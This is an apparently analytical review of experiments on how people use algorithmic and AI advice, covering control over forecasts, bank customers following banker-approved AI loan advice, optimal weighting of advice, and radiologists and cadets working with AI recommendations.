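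In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), Cheng and Chouldechova repeated an earlier study with participants from two online platforms, MTurk and Prolific. They describe their results as only partly confirming that people become more willing to use a model when they can change its predictions, and they stress that such findings are difficult to reproduce. In a 2022 workshop paper on the same work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, they connect that difficulty to recruiting participants online. Most of the evidence in the table also comes from online participants, so the effect may depend more on who takes part than the table suggests.

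The finding that 2 percentiles work as well as 10 is also less certain than the basic effect. Morrison, Innes and colleagues gave 159 people the test-score task and let them adjust the algorithm's forecasts fully, by up to 30 per cent or by up to 2 per cent. They report that people with more control followed the algorithm more closely. Everyone in their experiment saw the forecasts, so they measured reliance rather than uptake, and the two can differ. But Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people with more control moved further from the algorithm, so the results on reliance still conflict.

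### What the changes cost

In the bike-rental experiment, giving people the final say improved their decisions but still left them worse than the model's. The average error was 128 bikes among people who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or reject them, 110 among those who could change each prediction by up to 50 bikes, and 100 among those who could use the predictions freely. The model's own average error was about 80.

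A rough calculation suggests that allowing limited changes reduced error because more people accepted the model. In the group that could make no changes, 47 people accepted the model and 45 rejected it, and the group's average error was 128 bikes. If the 47 had the model's average error of 80, the other 45 must have been off by about 179 on average. In the group with limited changes, 65 people accepted the model and 23 rejected it. If those 23 were also off by 179, the 65 were off by about 85, slightly more than the model's 80.

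On these assumptions, people's changes added about 5 bikes to the model's error, but anyone who switched from their own predictions to the adjustable model cut their error by more than 90 bikes. A moderate rise in uptake therefore more than made up for the added error. The airline experiment is a reason for caution, since the people who reject an adjustable model may be worse forecasters than those who reject an unchangeable one. In that case, the 65 did better than the 85.

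The same reasoning applies to any such arrangement. Let *h* be people's average error on their own, *m* the model's error, and *a* the error of the model's predictions after people have changed them. Let *u*₀ be the share of people who accept the model without changes and *u*₁ the share who accept it with them. If people who reject the model are equally accurate under both arrangements, allowing changes lowers the average error when

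*u*₁(*h* − *a*) > *u*₀(*h* − *m*)

With the bike figures, the left side is 0.739 × (179 − 85), or about 69, and the right side is 0.511 × (179 − 80), or about 51. The advantage would have disappeared only if people had worsened the model's predictions by about 30 bikes, six times as much as they apparently did.

If the bank requires everyone to use the model, both shares are 1 and the condition reduces to *a* < *m*. Letting people change the predictions can no longer increase use of the model, so it helps only if the changes make the predictions more accurate. In the bike experiment they did not, on average, so an organisation that could require use of the model would have done best to keep its predictions unchanged, with an error of 80 rather than 100 or 110.

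The share-price experiment had the same pattern. Students' average error was €16.2 when they had to take or leave the algorithm, €15.1 when they could adjust it, and €13.4 among those who used its forecasts unaltered. But imposing a model has drawbacks that these averages don't measure. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees who must use an imperfect model exclusively may become dissatisfied or push for a change. Forecasters may also have information that the model lacks, in which case larger adjustments can improve accuracy.

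Of the 68 people who had a lower average error than the bike model, 67 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that seeing the predictions helped people to find and correct the model's shortcomings. That may be true of some, but chance could produce a similar result. Over only 20 predictions, someone who randomly adjusts the model's good predictions will sometimes finish slightly ahead of it, whereas someone who predicts without the model and is typically off by 179 will almost never do so. The count therefore shows that people almost always needed access to the model to beat it, but not how many of them recognised its errors.

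Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept the model more readily if they understood it. Half of the participants saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the predictions. Among those who had to choose, 63.9 per cent of the people who saw the charts accepted the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of the others, which is not a significant difference. Errors were slightly lower among people who saw the charts, at 109 bikes against 116, but this difference was not significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Participants saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to choose, so better-timed explanations might have a larger effect.

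### Influence over the model instead of its answers

If people mainly want to be involved, an organisation could let them help set up the algorithm without letting them change its output. Gubaydullina and colleagues tested this with another group of students, who could choose how much weight the algorithm gave to investor mood, one of its four inputs. In that group, 58 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 44 per cent of students who had no influence over it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

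Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over results and that a general opportunity to influence the algorithm is not enough, but their groups of just over 50 students each are too small to support this firmly. The gap between 58 per cent and the 69 per cent who chose the algorithm when they could change its output could also be due to chance. The students knew, too, that the input they controlled mattered less than the other three. Influence over the input had the advantage of not reducing accuracy. The students who used it had an average error of €13.3, practically the same as the unaltered algorithm.

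Cheng and Chouldechova's results are more mixed. People became more willing to use a model when they could choose the type of algorithm that the researchers would train, but not when they could change its inputs. Letting people both choose the algorithm and change its predictions did not increase their willingness more than either option alone. Some people seem to need some control, and either of these two kinds is enough for them, since the effects should have added up if each kind met a separate need.

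### Why a little control might be enough

The results fit poorly with the idea Dietvorst and colleagues began with, that people dislike errors they can do nothing about and would accept a model if they could step in when they thought it was wrong. Moving each forecast by 2 percentiles can take at most 2 percentiles off an average error of 17.5. If people wanted to correct mistakes, they should have found the model more attractive when they could move its forecasts by 10 percentiles, and more attractive still when they could replace 10 forecasts outright and so correct the ones for students it had badly misjudged, but uptake was about the same in each case.

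However, each participant saw only one of these limits. Bigman and Gray found that a decision-maker's success rate had no detectable effect on people who had nothing to compare it with, and the size of a limit on changes may also have little effect on people who see only one limit. People allowed to change the algorithm's answers by up to 2 percentiles may have hoped to correct errors without working out how few they could correct.

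People may also value control for its own sake. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured how much people would pay for it. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated the chances of each. Given those estimates, people interested only in money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the choices. Participants did so in 64.9 per cent, and on average were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings to keep control.

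Overconfidence cannot explain the gap, because the 56.4 per cent already takes people's own estimates into account. It does matter when participants are compared with people whose estimates are accurate. In a 2012 version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20 per cent more likely than such people to choose control. Overconfidence explained some of that difference, but 34 per cent of it could be explained only by a preference for control. Someone who rejects a forecasting model could likewise be overconfident, prefer control, or both.

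Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) also found that people value making their own choices for its own sake, though how strongly they do so varies widely. This variation may help explain why some people decline a model even when they can change its answers, while others accept one they cannot change.

If people use an algorithm more because they like having control, being able to change a human's forecasts should make them use those more too. Dietvorst and colleagues found this in another experiment. They offered 2,014 people either an algorithm's forecasts or a previous participant's, and let some of them change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles. Being able to make changes raised the share who chose the algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose the human's from 21 to 41 per cent. The two increases are statistically indistinguishable, so the effect probably has little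 to do with distrust of machines. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that participants expected both forecasters to make mistakes, which would also fit the explanation that people hope to correct errors.

Responsibility better explains why the amount of control matters so little. Neither the quiz bets nor the human forecaster accounts for this. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* proposes that people want to be the author of what happens to them, and cites the forecasting experiments as an example. People may need to contribute only a little to feel like the author. Someone who moves a forecast from the 62nd percentile to the 63rd has barely changed it, but can now regard it as partly their own work.

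The forecasting experiments can't separate the effect of responsibility from a general taste for control, because anyone who could change a forecast also became partly responsible for it. That responsibility was also weak, since participants who were wrong lost only part of a small bonus and didn't have to justify the error to anyone. A loan officer whose manager will ask about every default might find a 2-point adjustment far too small for her to take responsibility for the decision.

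### What people give up for control

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, compared how control and results affect people's preference for an algorithm. They report 841 participants in total, but the three experiments they describe had 211, 210 and 210, which add up to 631. In the first, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each adviser either invested the money automatically or made a recommendation that the participant could refuse, and the promised return was either 3 or 21 per cent.

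The promised return affected participants' preference for the algorithm far more than having the final say did. A higher return from the algorithm raised the average preference from 2.57 to 4.97, while having the final say over its decision raised it from 3.49 to 3.99. In the second experiment, where participants received £1 that they believed they were investing in the stock market, having the final say had no detectable effect.

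In the third experiment, which was about dating, people chose between an algorithm and a human matchmaker whose matches were 75 or 95 per cent accurate. Here, having the final say raised the average preference for the algorithm more (from 2.66 to 4.36) than higher accuracy did (from 2.89 to 4.19). People can agree that a 21 per cent return is better than a 3 per cent one, but they may disagree with a matchmaker about who would suit them, so it makes sense to want a veto.

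Differences in the choices people faced may explain why control seemed to matter less in the investment results than in the forecasting experiments, where money was also at stake and a little control had a large effect. Schaap and colleagues made people choose between two advisers, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues let them reject the adviser and rely on themselves. A return seven times as high is also a very large reward for giving up control, and a smaller difference would probably have made control look more important. People evidently will pay for control, as they did in the quiz experiment, but only up to a limit.

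### Control when the final say is already there

People who are free to ignore an algorithm already have the final say, but they might rely on it more if they had more control. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* with 181 people who rated three fictional job applicants. Participants rated each applicant, saw a recommendation, and were then free to change their rating or keep it.

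With no further control, people practically ignored the recommendations, giving them an average weight of 0.06. The average was 0.30 among those who could set the system's priorities, for example by stressing work experience over communication skills. It was 0.25 when the recommendation supposedly came from a colleague who had used the AI, and 0.33 when an experienced colleague had supposedly checked the AI's recommendations. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the condition with the experienced colleague differed significantly from the one with no further control.

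A few people who moved sharply away from the advice may have pulled the average of 0.06 down. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.64. With an average of 0.06, the standard deviation could be no higher than 0.24 if every weight lay between 0 and 1, so Zysk and colleagues can't have limited the weights to that range. The 0.30 for people who set the priorities is too close to 0.33 to show that a colleague's check works better than direct control.

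The priorities people chose did not change the recommendations. If choosing them really did lead that group to give the recommendations more weight, merely feeling in control can increase reliance. That would be further evidence against the idea that people want control so that they can correct errors. The colleague's check gave participants neither extra control nor a feeling of it, so any effect it had must come from confidence in the colleague or in a recommendation that someone had already checked.

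## Do customers follow AI advice more when a person has approved it?

Patients say they prefer a doctor to be in charge of the AI, but it is less clear whether people follow AI advice more often when a professional has approved it. In a field experiment at a German savings bank, customers followed advice considerably more when an employee had the final say over the AI's advice than when it came from an AI alone. Several other experiments, mostly with estimates and forecasts, found no such increase.

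### How the bankers changed the advice

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict default from seven facts, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. It correctly predicted the outcome of 73 per cent of loans not used in its training.

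Twenty-seven bankers from two branches each assessed ten loans in September 2021. They rated the risk on a seven-level scale and recommended for or against investing. They then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both answers. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about the rating instead of copying an answer. Bankers could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

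The bankers' recommendations agreed with the AI's in about 58 per cent of cases before they saw its rating and 70 per cent afterwards, so the AI influenced their judgement without replacing it. Their revised recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. But with only 27 bankers, the result is compatible with their being anywhere from roughly 8 points less accurate than the AI to 2 points more accurate. The bankers showed no sign of improving the advice, so customers had no good reason to expect better advice because a banker was involved.

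Customers later received advice on ten of the loans. The researchers told customers that the advice came from one banker, but they used the bankers' most common final answer for each loan. The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans. They disagreed about whether to invest in two loans, and each was right about one of those. They gave different risk ratings to six loans, including those two.

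### What the customers did

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers visiting the two branches. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of the ten loans. Customers who invested would get the money back with interest if the borrower repaid the loan and lose all of it if the borrower defaulted. They made every decision twice, before and after seeing the advice. At least one in ten customers would be paid the proceeds of one randomly chosen decision.

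Yang and colleagues randomly assigned customers to read that the advice came from an AI, from a banker who had worked with an AI, or simply from a banker. The last two groups received the same advice. They analysed 130 customers, 42 to 45 in each group, after excluding seven who gave the same answers throughout.

The simplest comparison uses the four loans for which the AI and the bankers gave identical recommendations and risk ratings:

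| Described source of the advice | Decisions that matched the advice before customers saw it | Decisions that matched it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Banker who had worked with an AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

On these loans, the AI's advice had no overall effect on customers' decisions, while the same advice from a banker raised agreement by almost 14 percentage points. In a regression on all ten loans that controlled for customers' age, attitude to risk and first decisions, the banker's involvement raised the chance of following the advice by 15.5 percentage points.

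The 15.5-point estimate comes from the same four loans as the table, although the regression includes all ten. The advice on those four was always correct. On the other six, the two groups received different advice, and the regression gives each version of the advice its own baseline, so it can't separate the effect of the banker's involvement from the effect of the different advice. Those six loans help only to estimate the influence of things like age.

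Yang and colleagues also divided the loans by the risk rating in the advice. The banker's involvement raised agreement by 21.3 points for riskier loans and by 9.4 points for safer ones, and only the first figure was statistically significant. They take this as a sign that people value a human adviser more when they are uncertain. But each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The estimate for riskier loans also depends on only two loans, which the advice warned against and which both defaulted. Customers may instead have been more willing to listen to a banker who told them not to invest.

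### Whether following the advice paid

According to Yang and colleagues, customers who knew a banker was involved earned about 45 per cent more after receiving advice than those who believed the advice came from an AI alone. The gain came entirely from the riskier loans.

The 45 per cent is based on the logarithm of each payoff plus one, so it does not mean 45 per cent more euros. On that scale, the step from €0 to €100 is more than five times as large as the step from €100 to €231, the highest possible payoff. If customers gained only by avoiding loans that defaulted, about eight fewer losses per 100 decisions would produce the whole effect. That would be worth about €8 per decision, or roughly 7 per cent of the average payoff.

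Across all three groups, the average payoff per loan fell from €115.2 for customers' first decisions to €110.8 for their final decisions, made after they had seen the advice. It fell because, under the loan terms, a customer who followed every recommendation from the banker would have averaged about €111, and one who followed every recommendation from the AI about €107. Both advisers warned against the loan that would have paid €231, and both recommended one that defaulted. Payoffs varied less after the advice, which a cautious customer might appreciate. Relying on the banker's advice was profitable on the four loans behind the main result because that advice was right, but following it on all ten would have left the average customer slightly worse off than keeping their first decisions.

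### Why a banker's involvement might persuade

Yang and colleagues included the third group, which heard only about a banker, to test whether customers value the combination of a banker and an AI because each can catch the other's mistakes. If so, customers who knew about the AI should have followed the advice more than those who didn't. They followed it 5.4 points less, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from combined skill, although customers could have thought the AI made the advice more accurate but also disliked it, and the two reactions could have cancelled out.

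The descriptions that customers read also differed in other ways. Both groups that heard about the AI learned that, in a test, it had identified 70 per cent of the borrowers who defaulted, but no group received an accuracy figure for the banker. Both groups that heard about a banker read that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead them, while the AI's description gave no similar assurance. Trusting the banker for that reason would be sensible. The customers had also chosen to visit a branch, so they may have trusted bankers more than people who manage their money online do.

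To remove some of these differences, Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment with German-speaking participants in the summer of 2024 and analysed data from 87 of them. Everyone received the same advice on the same ten loans and read that it was correct in about 70 per cent of cases. Half believed the advice came from an AI, and half believed it came from a banker with access to one.

Final decisions matched the advice 65 per cent of the time when it came from the AI and 71 per cent when it came from the banker, a difference just short of statistical significance. With the usual controls, the effect was 7.1 points and significant. This is less than half the effect in the branches, though the samples are too small to show that the two effects differ. Attitudes to AI may have changed since 2021, when ChatGPT did not yet exist, but the online participants were also younger and had no relationship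 with the bank.

Before learning who would advise them, participants guessed that a banker would be right 65 per cent of the time, an AI 69 per cent and a banker with an AI 76 per cent. Adjusting for these expectations hardly changed the effect.

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people feel about relying on an adviser. The banker's involvement increased this trust among participants who had been unsure of their first decisions, and participants who felt more of it followed the advice more often. In the theory of persuasion the paper uses, the banker is a "peripheral cue", something that persuades people without giving them any information about the quality of the advice.

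Emotional trust explains only a small part of the result, however. Controlling for it reduced the effect of the banker's involvement from 7.1 points to 5.9. Participants also rated their trust after making their final decisions, so some may have felt comfortable with the advice because they had already followed it. The researchers found no similar role for cognitive trust, which is confidence in the adviser's competence, but answers to their three questions about it were so weakly correlated that they dropped one question. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that the banker's involvement persuaded people than of how it persuaded them.

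A study of real investors supports the idea that people find human contact reassuring. *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) examined a Vanguard investment service where an algorithm manages each client's portfolio and a human adviser explains it. Vanguard assigned advisers mainly by workload, so the matching was close to random. In calm markets, clients whose adviser had a good record of keeping clients were about 23 per cent less likely to quit than clients whose adviser had a poor one. Human advisers made even more difference in turbulent markets.

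These advisers had no influence over the returns. The effect was almost as large (21 per cent) among experienced clients, who had already seen how the algorithm performed, so Greig and colleagues infer that advisers mainly relieve a lasting discomfort with automation rather than give clients accurate information about the algorithm. But the advisers also helped with tax and estate planning, and some clients may have stayed for that. The study compares better and worse advisers, so it can't show what would happen without one, and none of them had the final say over the portfolio.

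### Experiments that found no effect

*The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from an algorithm, a human expert and a "human-in-the-loop" system that combined the two. Participants expected the combined system to be the most accurate, as Yang and colleagues' online participants did, but they didn't use its advice more.

Some participants also received information about accuracy. They used advice from every source more, and relied more on whichever source was more accurate, whether or not a human was involved. This suggests that the missing accuracy figure for the banker was a weakness of the German field experiment, although it probably worked against the banker. Cillo and colleagues conclude that an organisation should show that its combined system is more accurate rather than assume that people will prefer it.

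In two preregistered experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, people gave no more weight to advice attributed to both a person and an algorithm than to advice attributed to the algorithm alone. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues had expected a human contribution to make algorithmic advice more acceptable. Everyone received the same advice, only the description of its source varied, and participants could see that the algorithm was good but not perfect. They discounted advice less when they believed it came at least partly from an algorithm than when they believed it came only from a person.

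People may still choose hybrid human–algorithm advice when offered it. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people forecasting geopolitical events said they preferred hybrid advice to advice from a human or an algorithm alone, but it was no more persuasive. How close the advice was to a participant's first estimate and how confident the adviser seemed mattered more. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants who had to pick an adviser before seeing any advice tended to pick hybrid ones. But hybrid advice made no difference to how they revised their forecasts, and having it available did not make them more accurate.

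These studies outnumber the German one, but they don't refute it. "Hybrid" advice can be a blend of two estimates that no person has approved, and participants forecasting a foreign election have little need for reassurance. The bank's customers were deciding whether to risk money on a borrower, with advice from someone at their own bank. They were given a recommendation and a risk level but no reasons, so they had little except the source to judge the advice by.

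When people can read the advice, its source may matter less. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated advice written by experts above advice written by AI on eight of ten qualities, including trust and intention to rely on it. Correctly naming the source significantly changed only one of the ten ratings, how well the advice seemed to fit the situation. Participants rated the advice but did not invest, so the comparison with the German customers is loose.

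### When the approved advice is wrong

If a banker's approval persuades people without telling them anything about quality, it should make them follow bad advice more as well as good advice. Like the loan officer who can't tell good advice from bad, a customer gains from this only if the advice is right more often than she is. If she is right about a proportion *p* of loans, the advice is right about a proportion *q*, and approval makes her more likely by *d* to give way whenever the two disagree, then

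change in her accuracy = *d* × (*q* − *p*)

This holds for any yes-or-no decision, even if the customer and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes. If the customer is right 60 per cent of the time, the advice is right 70 per cent of the time, and approval makes her 15 points more likely to follow the advice when she disagrees with it, her accuracy rises by 1.5 points. If the advice is right only 50 per cent of the time, her accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Even a strongly persuasive cue makes little difference to accuracy when the advice is about as accurate as the customer.

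The field experiment cannot show this harm, because its main result comes from loans on which the advice was right. The online experiment offers a hint of it. Three of its ten recommendations were wrong, all on loans that the advice rated as riskier. The banker's involvement raised agreement by 8.9 points on the six riskier loans and by a statistically insignificant 3.7 points on the four safer ones, where the advice was always right. If approval had affected only good advice, it would have had to raise agreement by about 18 points on the three riskier loans where the advice was right, and participants had no way of knowing which those were. Yang and colleagues don't report results for right and wrong advice separately, but they warn that a human in the loop may lead people to rely too much on poor advice.

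People often can't make up for this by judging the advice themselves. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, an MIT study by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), found that participants were inclined to follow the AI's inaccurate answers even when these were potentially harmful. Participants also trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had given them. The researchers report that increase only for accurate answers, but patients who can't tell which answers are accurate would have little reason to limit their extra trust to those.

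A bank could therefore make its advice more persuasive without making it better. Customers in the German experiment read that the banker always decided on the final recommendation, but not how often bankers had changed the AI's advice or whether their changes had helped. A banker who approved every recommendation without reading it might have reassured them just as much.

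## How much weight do people give to advice they are free to ignore?

When people estimate numbers and are free to ignore advice, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it, even when moving further would make them more accurate. How much accuracy they lose depends on how much better the adviser's estimates are than their own.

### The best weight

Suppose the loan officer has to value a house that an applicant offers as security. Her valuations are right on average, with a standard deviation of €20,000, which is roughly the size of her typical error. The software's valuations are also right on average, with a standard deviation of €10,000. If the two err independently, the most accurate combination uses this rule:

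best weight on the adviser = person's error variance / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so in thousands of euros the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. The rule comes from the way errors combine. If the officer gives the software a weight of *w* and her own valuation the remaining 1 − *w*, the variance of her final error is

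(1 − *w*)² × 400 + *w*² × 100

which is smallest when *w* is 0.8.

| Weight on the software | Typical error of the final valuation |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | €20,000 |
| 0.3 | €14,300 |
| 0.6 | €10,000 |
| 0.8 | €8,900 |
| 1 (adopts it) | €10,000 |

An officer who gives the software's valuation a weight of 0.3 still does much better than she would without it, but the bank would do even better by using that valuation unchanged. Her final say improves on the software's valuation only if she gives it a weight between 0.6 and 1.

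*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* derives the same rule for a person who updates her beliefs rationally, based on how accurate she thinks each source is. An officer who gives the software a weight of 0.3 is therefore acting as if its typical error were about €31,000, three times the true figure, or as if her own were only about €6,500. People do respond somewhat to differences in accuracy. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that they adjust the weight to their own and the adviser's characteristics, but less well than they could.

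The rule changes if the officer and the software make the same mistakes, perhaps because both rely on outdated sale prices. With σₚ for the person's standard deviation, σₐ for the adviser's and ρ for the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

(σₚ² − ρσₚσₐ) / (σₚ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₚσₐ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the software's valuation in the example is 1. The officer should adopt that valuation, because including her own would not improve the estimate.

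Private information, by contrast, lowers the best weight to give the software. If visiting the houses reduces the officer's typical error to €10,000, the best weight falls to 0.5 and the combined error to about €7,100. She can do better by varying the weight, following the software closely for ordinary houses and hardly at all for a house whose damp cellar isn't in the software's data. A low average weight is therefore a mistake only if the person knew too little to justify it.

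### Laypeople and professionals

People discount advice from other people too, so a low weight on an algorithm's advice does not in itself show distrust of algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and varied only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a man in a photograph was and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. The estimate was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from people.

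People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the experiment about strangers, and on average the researchers expected people to give human advice more weight.

People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment, 671 people learned that their advice came either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 participants. The best weight is about 0.5 for one other person and almost 1 for an average of 314 people. Participants gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they fell short of the best weight by far more with the algorithm.

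People also preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whose estimate of an American state's rank by number of airline passengers would determine their bonus. Eighty-eight per cent chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66 per cent chose it over themselves. People were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases and more confident in themselves than in another participant, which suggests that confidence in their own estimates explains the difference. They chose before seeing the algorithm make any mistakes, so the result does not contradict the 2015 experiments.

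Logg and colleagues also compared 301 laypeople with 70 American national security professionals, who make forecasts at work more often. Both groups guessed the man's weight and estimated the chances of three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The laypeople again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The laypeople's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice came from an algorithm, but about equally accurate when it came from a person. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate.

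That conclusion depends on three events, and the advice about them was not very good. The advice gave a 12 per cent chance of sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage, but a government imposed such sanctions two days before the deadline. The advice averaged about 0.68 on the Brier score, a measure of squared error that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. Giving every event a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.50. The evidence that the professionals discounted the advice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they were wrong to do so.

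### Radiologists who moved towards the AI without improving

An MIT-led experiment provides better evidence about experts, because it measured the information they had that the AI lacked. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. For some patients they also saw the AI's probabilities, for some the clinical history, and for some both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

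The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the AI's judgement and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3 per cent closer to the AI's but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' error by 4 per cent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

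Hostility to the AI probably doesn't explain this result, since only 16 per cent of the radiologists thought it inaccurate and 13 per cent thought it unlikely to help in practice. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either. The average combines opposite effects. The AI's probabilities helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent or when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist was already confident that the abnormality was absent.

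To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources of evidence. They used odds, the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and fitted this equation:

log odds with the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds without the AI)

An ideal reasoner would give full weight both to their own evidence (*d* = 1) and to whatever the AI's evidence adds to it (*b* = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence "automation neglect".

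Automation neglect, which means giving AI advice too little weight, reduces the benefit of good advice but can't explain cases where advice makes decisions worse. Someone who makes only this mistake adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so she still ends up closer to the best estimate than she began.

The harm came from a different mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call "signal dependence neglect". The radiologists treated the AI's evidence as entirely new, although it came from the same X-ray and partly repeated what they had already taken into account.

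Suppose that 20 per cent of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60 per cent, while the AI puts it at 40. Both estimates are based on the same shadow, so the AI's lower figure should lead her to lower hers. If the AI's estimate were independent evidence, she should instead raise hers to 80, because 40 per cent is twice the usual rate and would count in favour of the abnormality. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, she would raise her estimate from 60 to about 65. In this example, giving the AI more weight without allowing for the shared evidence would make her less accurate.

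Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a radiologist who ignores the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings. In those readings, showing the AI's probability increased the average error by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another quarter, such a radiologist would move in the right direction without going too far, and the AI's probability reduced the error by 0.095. In the remaining half, where the radiologist could overshoot, the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost exactly cancel out.

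Because radiologists used the AI's evidence so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to leave most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen the AI's probabilities. The academic AI system looked only at images, and a more accurate one would change how the X-rays should be divided. The radiologists varied widely, and 48 per cent of them improved with the AI's help.

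People can underuse an AI because they underrate it or because they overrate their own judgment. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes a related experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. When the AI's confidence was very high, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. They mainly overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence about right but underrated the AI's. Telling fact-checkers how accurate the AI is may therefore not be enough, because they also need to learn how often they are wrong.

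### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identify aircraft as friendly or enemy within seconds, using features such as the shape of the tail. The cadets then saw a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

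| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |

Both the cadets and the public rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but they rejected correct advice just as often.

However, the measure exaggerates how much good advice people wasted. Kahn and colleagues appear to count correct advice as rejected whenever a participant didn't change their answer, even if that answer was already right. The percentages are also shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, only about half of which offered correct advice.

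In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets stuck to a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 6 per cent of rounds, and the public in about 19 per cent. On this estimate, both groups still did this more often than they followed wrong advice, but the cadets no longer look as reluctant as the public to take advice. The estimate is crude because the practice rounds had no time limit. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

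The cadets did respond to information about reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. That is sensible, since the best weight depends on an adviser's accuracy, not its type. The public responded to neither description.

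### Advice from language models

The advisers discussed so far gave only a number or a label, but a chatbot can also provide reasons for its advice. In an early test, *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from a GPT model. The weight they gave the advice did not depend significantly on whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human expert, whether it included a written justification, or even whether it was correct.

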